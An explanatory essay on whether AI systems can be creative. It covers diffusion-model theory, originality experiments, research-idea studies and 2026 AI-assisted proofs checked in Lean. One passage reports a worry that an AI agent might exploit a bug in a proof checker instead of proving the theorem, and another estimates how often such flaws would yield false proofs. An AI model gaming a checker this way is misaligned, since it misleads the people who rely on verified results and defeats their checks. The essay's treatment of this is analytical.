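- Transformation changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that would previously have made no sense. Non-Euclidean geometry did this when mathematicians gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

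Whether an idea breaks the rules or explores what they allow depends on how we describe the rules. When August Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, he broke with the assumption that carbon atoms form open chains. But he kept the rule that each atom makes a fixed number of bonds, so he was also exploring what that rule allowed.

Even if a model can only recombine its data, as people sometimes object, it still has a lot of room to produce new ideas. A set of 1,000 ideas can form 166 million groups of three. Nobody has examined more than a few of these groups, and the valuable ones are hard to find.

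### How an image model makes new pictures

In one case researchers understand the mechanism in detail. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. At each step, a network estimates what the clean picture looks like. For a given set of training pictures, the best possible estimate is an average in which each picture has a weight proportional to

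e^(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance between that picture and the noisy one, and σ is the strength of the noise. Suppose d² is 100 for one training picture and 110 for another. When σ² is 100, their weights are almost equal. When σ² has fallen to 1, the closer picture has 148 times the weight of the other. By the last steps, a single training picture has nearly all the weight, so a perfect estimator would only ever reproduce its training pictures. Real models produce pictures that are in no collection, so they must fall short of this optimum in some useful way.

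*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) traces the shortfall to two restrictions in convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood around it, and the network does the same calculation everywhere, without information about the pixel's position in the picture. The best estimate under these restrictions calculates the same weights as before, but separately for each neighbourhood, by comparing it with patches from anywhere in any training picture. One corner may therefore come to match a patch from one picture while the opposite corner matches a patch from another. Neighbourhoods overlap, so nearby patches have to fit together. The result is a mosaic of patches from the training data that can form a picture the data does not contain.

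Kamb and Ganguli turned this into a formula that needs only a measurement of neighbourhood size at each noise level, not a trained network. Given the same starting noise, the formula's pictures closely matched those of trained convolutional networks, with a median r² above 0.9 (1 is a perfect match). The theory also explains why such models sometimes draw a shirt with three sleeves. Each neighbourhood is small in the late steps, so the calculation does not keep track of the total number of sleeves.

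The match was weaker, at roughly 0.75, for networks with attention, which can connect distant parts of a picture. Researchers disagree about why the networks look only at small areas of a picture. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) cites a paper whose title says that locality "emerges from data statistics" rather than from the network's design. Either way, the networks are combining existing material almost literally, since the data contains every patch but not the whole picture. Nobody has an equally exact account of how a language model produces a new argument.

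### Original answers in artificial tasks

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on small artificial tasks where original answers can be counted. Some tasks require the model to discover new connections in a network of invented facts. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are 100 parents with 20 children each, which makes 19,000 pairs of siblings. The training text lists 5,000 of these pairs, each time naming two children and then their parent. The model has to produce more examples in the same form. An answer counts as original only if the two children are siblings and the pair is neither in the training text nor a repeat of an earlier answer.

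The natural method is to choose a parent first and then two of that parent's children, but the parent comes last in the text. By the time a model in ordinary training has to predict the parent, it has already seen both children and can recall whose they are. This training therefore does little to teach the model to choose the parent first, and the model may instead memorize which children appear together.

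Nagarajan and colleagues compared this with training the model to predict several tokens without seeing the correct earlier ones, and with diffusion training, which fills in the whole answer gradually. Both methods produced more varied and original answers, including on tasks that require new patterns. Those tasks stand in for work such as designing a mathematics problem or a protein.

Software normally varies a model's answers by choosing each token partly at random, which can spoil an answer halfway through. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried putting random noise at the start of the input instead, so the model could build a consistent answer around it. This worked about as well as the usual method, and sometimes better.

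These experiments reveal a weakness of next-token training, but leading models can avoid part of it by reasoning before they answer. For example, a model that writes "choose a parent first" in its notes has made the plan that the training text left out. The remedies are also modest changes to existing methods, so the experiments don't show that creativity needs an entirely different way of learning.

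### Whether models all give the same answers

A model can produce a new answer but repeat it to everyone who asks. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied this kind of repetition with about 26,000 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Plotted by meaning, the 1,250 metaphors appeared to form two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. Models from different companies seemed to produce much the same ideas, even with settings that encourage variety.

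Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. When they had a language model label each metaphor by what it compares time to, the labels did not fit the description of two groups, and neither did the results of three other kinds of analysis. They also think the original comparison was too easy, because *Artificial Hivemind* compared the similarity of answers to one request with that of answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time share a subject and a form, so they would look alike by that standard even if two poets had written them. They conclude that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request, though some remains after they allow for this.

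They also found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that developers would need to change how they train models. They do not claim to have settled whether the effect is real. Comparing the models with 1,250 people who each wrote one metaphor would be more informative than either comparison.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

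The evidence of repetition is clearer for research ideas. In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues had a language model propose 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in AI research, and only about 200 of every 4,000 were distinct. The team ranked these in a tournament. Experts then rated the best ones alongside ideas from other experts, without knowing which came from the model, and judged the model's ideas more novel.

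Si and colleagues' *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) tested whether the ideas were good in practice. The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from either the model or an expert. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in the ratings, on a ten-point scale.

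| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, the model's ideas scored higher than the experts' on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the study shows that the model's lead disappeared, not that its ideas were worse. The first reviewers often had to guess whether a proposal would work, and they evidently guessed too favourably about the model's. The model dates from 2024, so current ones may do better.

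The study also suggests that judging ideas is as much of an obstacle as having them. If experts can't reliably recognize a good idea before someone tests it, a laboratory can't simply generate thousands and keep the best. AI judges may not help much yet. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that AI reviewers focus on technical correctness and pay less attention to novelty than experts do.

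### Discovery by search

Mathematics is different because a program can check a proof. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of some theorem once in 10,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 50,000 of them all fail is

(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.7%

so the chance of at least one success is 99.3%. A model that is almost always wrong can thus be part of a system that almost always succeeds, provided that a reliable checker can find the correct proof among the failures.

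On average, the 50,000 attempts include five correct proofs. If the checker wrongly accepted 1% of the others, someone would have to sort the five correct proofs from about 500 incorrect ones. If it wrongly accepted only one in a million, the chance of any incorrect proof getting through would be about 5%.

The attempts also have to differ from one another. If only 5% were distinct, as with the research ideas, 50,000 attempts would be worth only 2,500, and the chance of success would fall to 22%. Search can't find a proof that the model would never propose, either. (Whether reinforcement learning makes models propose things they never would have before is disputed.)

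Search is far more likely to succeed when each part of an answer can be checked separately. Suppose a proof needs three steps, and the model gets each one right once in 10,000 attempts. If the checker can test only complete proofs, one attempt in a trillion succeeds. If it can test each step, 50,000 attempts at each step give a 98% chance of completing all three.

Few other fields have a way to check ideas that takes so little work. Testing 50,000 research ideas at 100 hours each, as in Si and colleagues' study, would take 5 million hours, or a year's work for 2,500 people.

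### The checker and the Riemann hypothesis

Lean, a programming language for proofs, gives mathematicians a checker of this kind. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small program called the kernel tests the logic of a proof against basic axioms. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, because a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another.

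The largest test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. This conjecture from 1859 concerns how far the number of primes strays from its expected value. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and no person has read it all. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

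Lean's kernel can accept a proof that is worthless because its author misstated the theorem or assumed the answer. The communities therefore used two programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement already in Mathlib. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

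The checkers can have flaws. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), one of Lean's developers recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being told to. He created a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

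That precaution matters more as searches grow. If a model finds a flaw in a checker once in a million attempts and a real proof once in ten million, a long search will return about ten false proofs for every real one.

As of 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't imply doubt about the Lean code.

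The check shows that the theorem is true, but not where the ideas came from. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* summarizes Alpöge's account. He says he began working intensively on 6 October and made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several existing methods. He set the direction of the research, and Claude suggested key ideas for combining the methods, including some he does not fully understand. In Boden's terms, this is combination. But Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and others can't judge how new the ideas are until someone explains them.

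### Other mathematical results of 2026

The table lists other major claims from the autumn of 2026, with the position in late November.

| Claim | Earlier human work | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down when an outside force acts (OpenAI, September) | Mathematicians were close, with results on related equations | Lean proof public; Clay considers the problem apparently settled |
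| The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension (OpenAI, October) | Proofs in up to three dimensions | Written and Lean proofs public |
| The exponential time hypothesis is false (OpenAI, October) | Most researchers assumed it was true | Proof public; three specialists are leading a review |
| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound (OpenAI, October) | Techniques from the 1980s | Five physicists accept the Lean proof; written proof withheld |
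| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Their own results on related equations | Data for a key step not yet public |

Several of these results continue earlier research. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Yang–Mills proof builds on the work of Tadeusz Balaban. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, it needed more skilled labour, which AI systems can now supply in quantity, rather than a new idea. The official problem has a second part, about the masses of particles, for which Witten sees no comparable starting point. He guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved that part, it would be better evidence of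 transformation than completing Balaban's programme.

The claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis is harder to explain as following the literature. The hypothesis sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems, and Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* notes that hundreds of papers rely on it. A model that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would not have tried to disprove it. If the disproof survives review, its conclusion is new, though its methods may be familiar.

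OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how much search one result can take. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion tokens. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

Even so, it is hard to tell what came from the model alone. OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had solved a related problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces the pair's approach to a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge kept in OpenAI's coding tool.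 OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was released, and that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence through training. No outside investigation has confirmed this. Even if it is true, OpenAI had learned from the rumour that problems of this kind could be solved.

In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

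### Counting the failures

A list of successes does not show how often a model fails. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a result, and some of these results are only partial solutions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification.

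OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. Three in 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors found within a day, and reviewing the rest will take much longer.

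Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős gives a clearer success rate for a commercial model because outsiders chose its 68 open problems in advance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, within the fixed budget. Across all attempts it reportedly solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solution. Nobody had published a solution to these problems, so even two correct answers show that a model can go beyond its data.

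Comparing the 3% with OpenAI's 9% would be misleading, because the models, problems and budgets differed, and OpenAI counted partial results. Neither figure measures how difficult the solved problems were. Experts have tried and failed many times to solve some open problems, while others have received little attention.

### Answers without understanding

Mathematicians have so far learned little from some of these proofs. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Anthropic's Levent Alpöge says his work with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint (*Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

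De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, so the Lean code doesn't qualify. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they become more secure once a reliable checker confirms the hypothesis, whether or not anyone follows the argument, so the result has the value Boden's definition requires. But mathematicians also want proofs to supply methods they can use elsewhere, and a proof nobody understands can't yet do that.

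*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a proposal by the mathematician Terence Tao that his field should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. Digestion would also help settle how creative the models were, since the 17 million lines may contain a new concept that other mathematicians will adopt, or only routine steps, and we can't tell which from the number of lines.

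### Science without a proof checker

Discoveries are harder to establish in other sciences. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The dispute is over who discovered the enzymes, which may well be new to science. A model can get an idea from a user's message as well as from its training data, so searching the training data would not be enough to show that the idea was the model's own.

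Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have found the answers in their training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach.

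These agents could test whether a program ran and whether a number improved, but they had no comparable test of whether an experiment answered the question or whether the answer was interesting. Si and colleagues' reviewers had similar trouble judging ideas before the experiments were run, so people don't have a quick test for this either.

### Does search count as creativity?

Discovery by search takes more than luck and persistence. If a proof is 100 characters long and written with 30 symbols, there are about 10¹⁴⁸ possible strings of that length. A program typing at random would need about that many attempts to find the proof, while the model in the earlier example needs 10,000. Picking the proof out of all possible strings takes about 491 bits of information. The search supplies 13 of these, and the model's sense of what a proof should look like supplies the other 478. The model learned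 this largely from human mathematics, but mathematicians also learn it from other people.

Human mathematicians also try many approaches and abandon most of them, usually without publishing the failures. If we call their successes creative, the number of a machine's failed attempts alone is not a reason to call its successes uncreative. A high number may suggest that the machine has poorer judgement about which approach to try first.

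Search can also find ideas that look unlikely from a model's data. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times, but its search rated it highly. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be a similar moment for mathematics. In Boden's terms, AlphaGo's move was exploration, because the rules of Go already fixed what counts as winning.

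Transformation is harder to reach by search because it can change what counts as success. Lean can check a proof that uses a new definition, but not whether the definition is worth having. Mathematicians decide that over years, by seeing what else they can do with it. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent anything as important as the transformer, and this doubt is about ideas of this kind. No result from 2026 is a clear example of transformation, but mathematicians don't understand the longest proofs well enough to rule it out.

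The discoveries also give mixed evidence about learning from little data. An open problem has no published solution to imitate, so a model has to apply what it learned from other problems. This weighs against the strongest claims that models generalize poorly, at least in mathematics. But the attempts are also a kind of experience, and the models used a great deal of it. Patel estimates that a person encounters 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, so the 130 billion tokens spent on the Navier–Stokes problem equal the amount that 650 people encounter. A fairer comparison might be with all the mathematicians who worked on the problem over about 90 years, but nobody has counted their attempts.

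Finding a proof doesn't by itself make the model better at the next problem, because the search doesn't change the model's parameters. A laboratory can train the next model on the proof, but a new technique comes with few worked examples, a difficulty that Forethought calls the paradigm tax. If mathematicians reduce the 250,000 pages to a short explanation with exercises, both students and models will have something much better to learn from.
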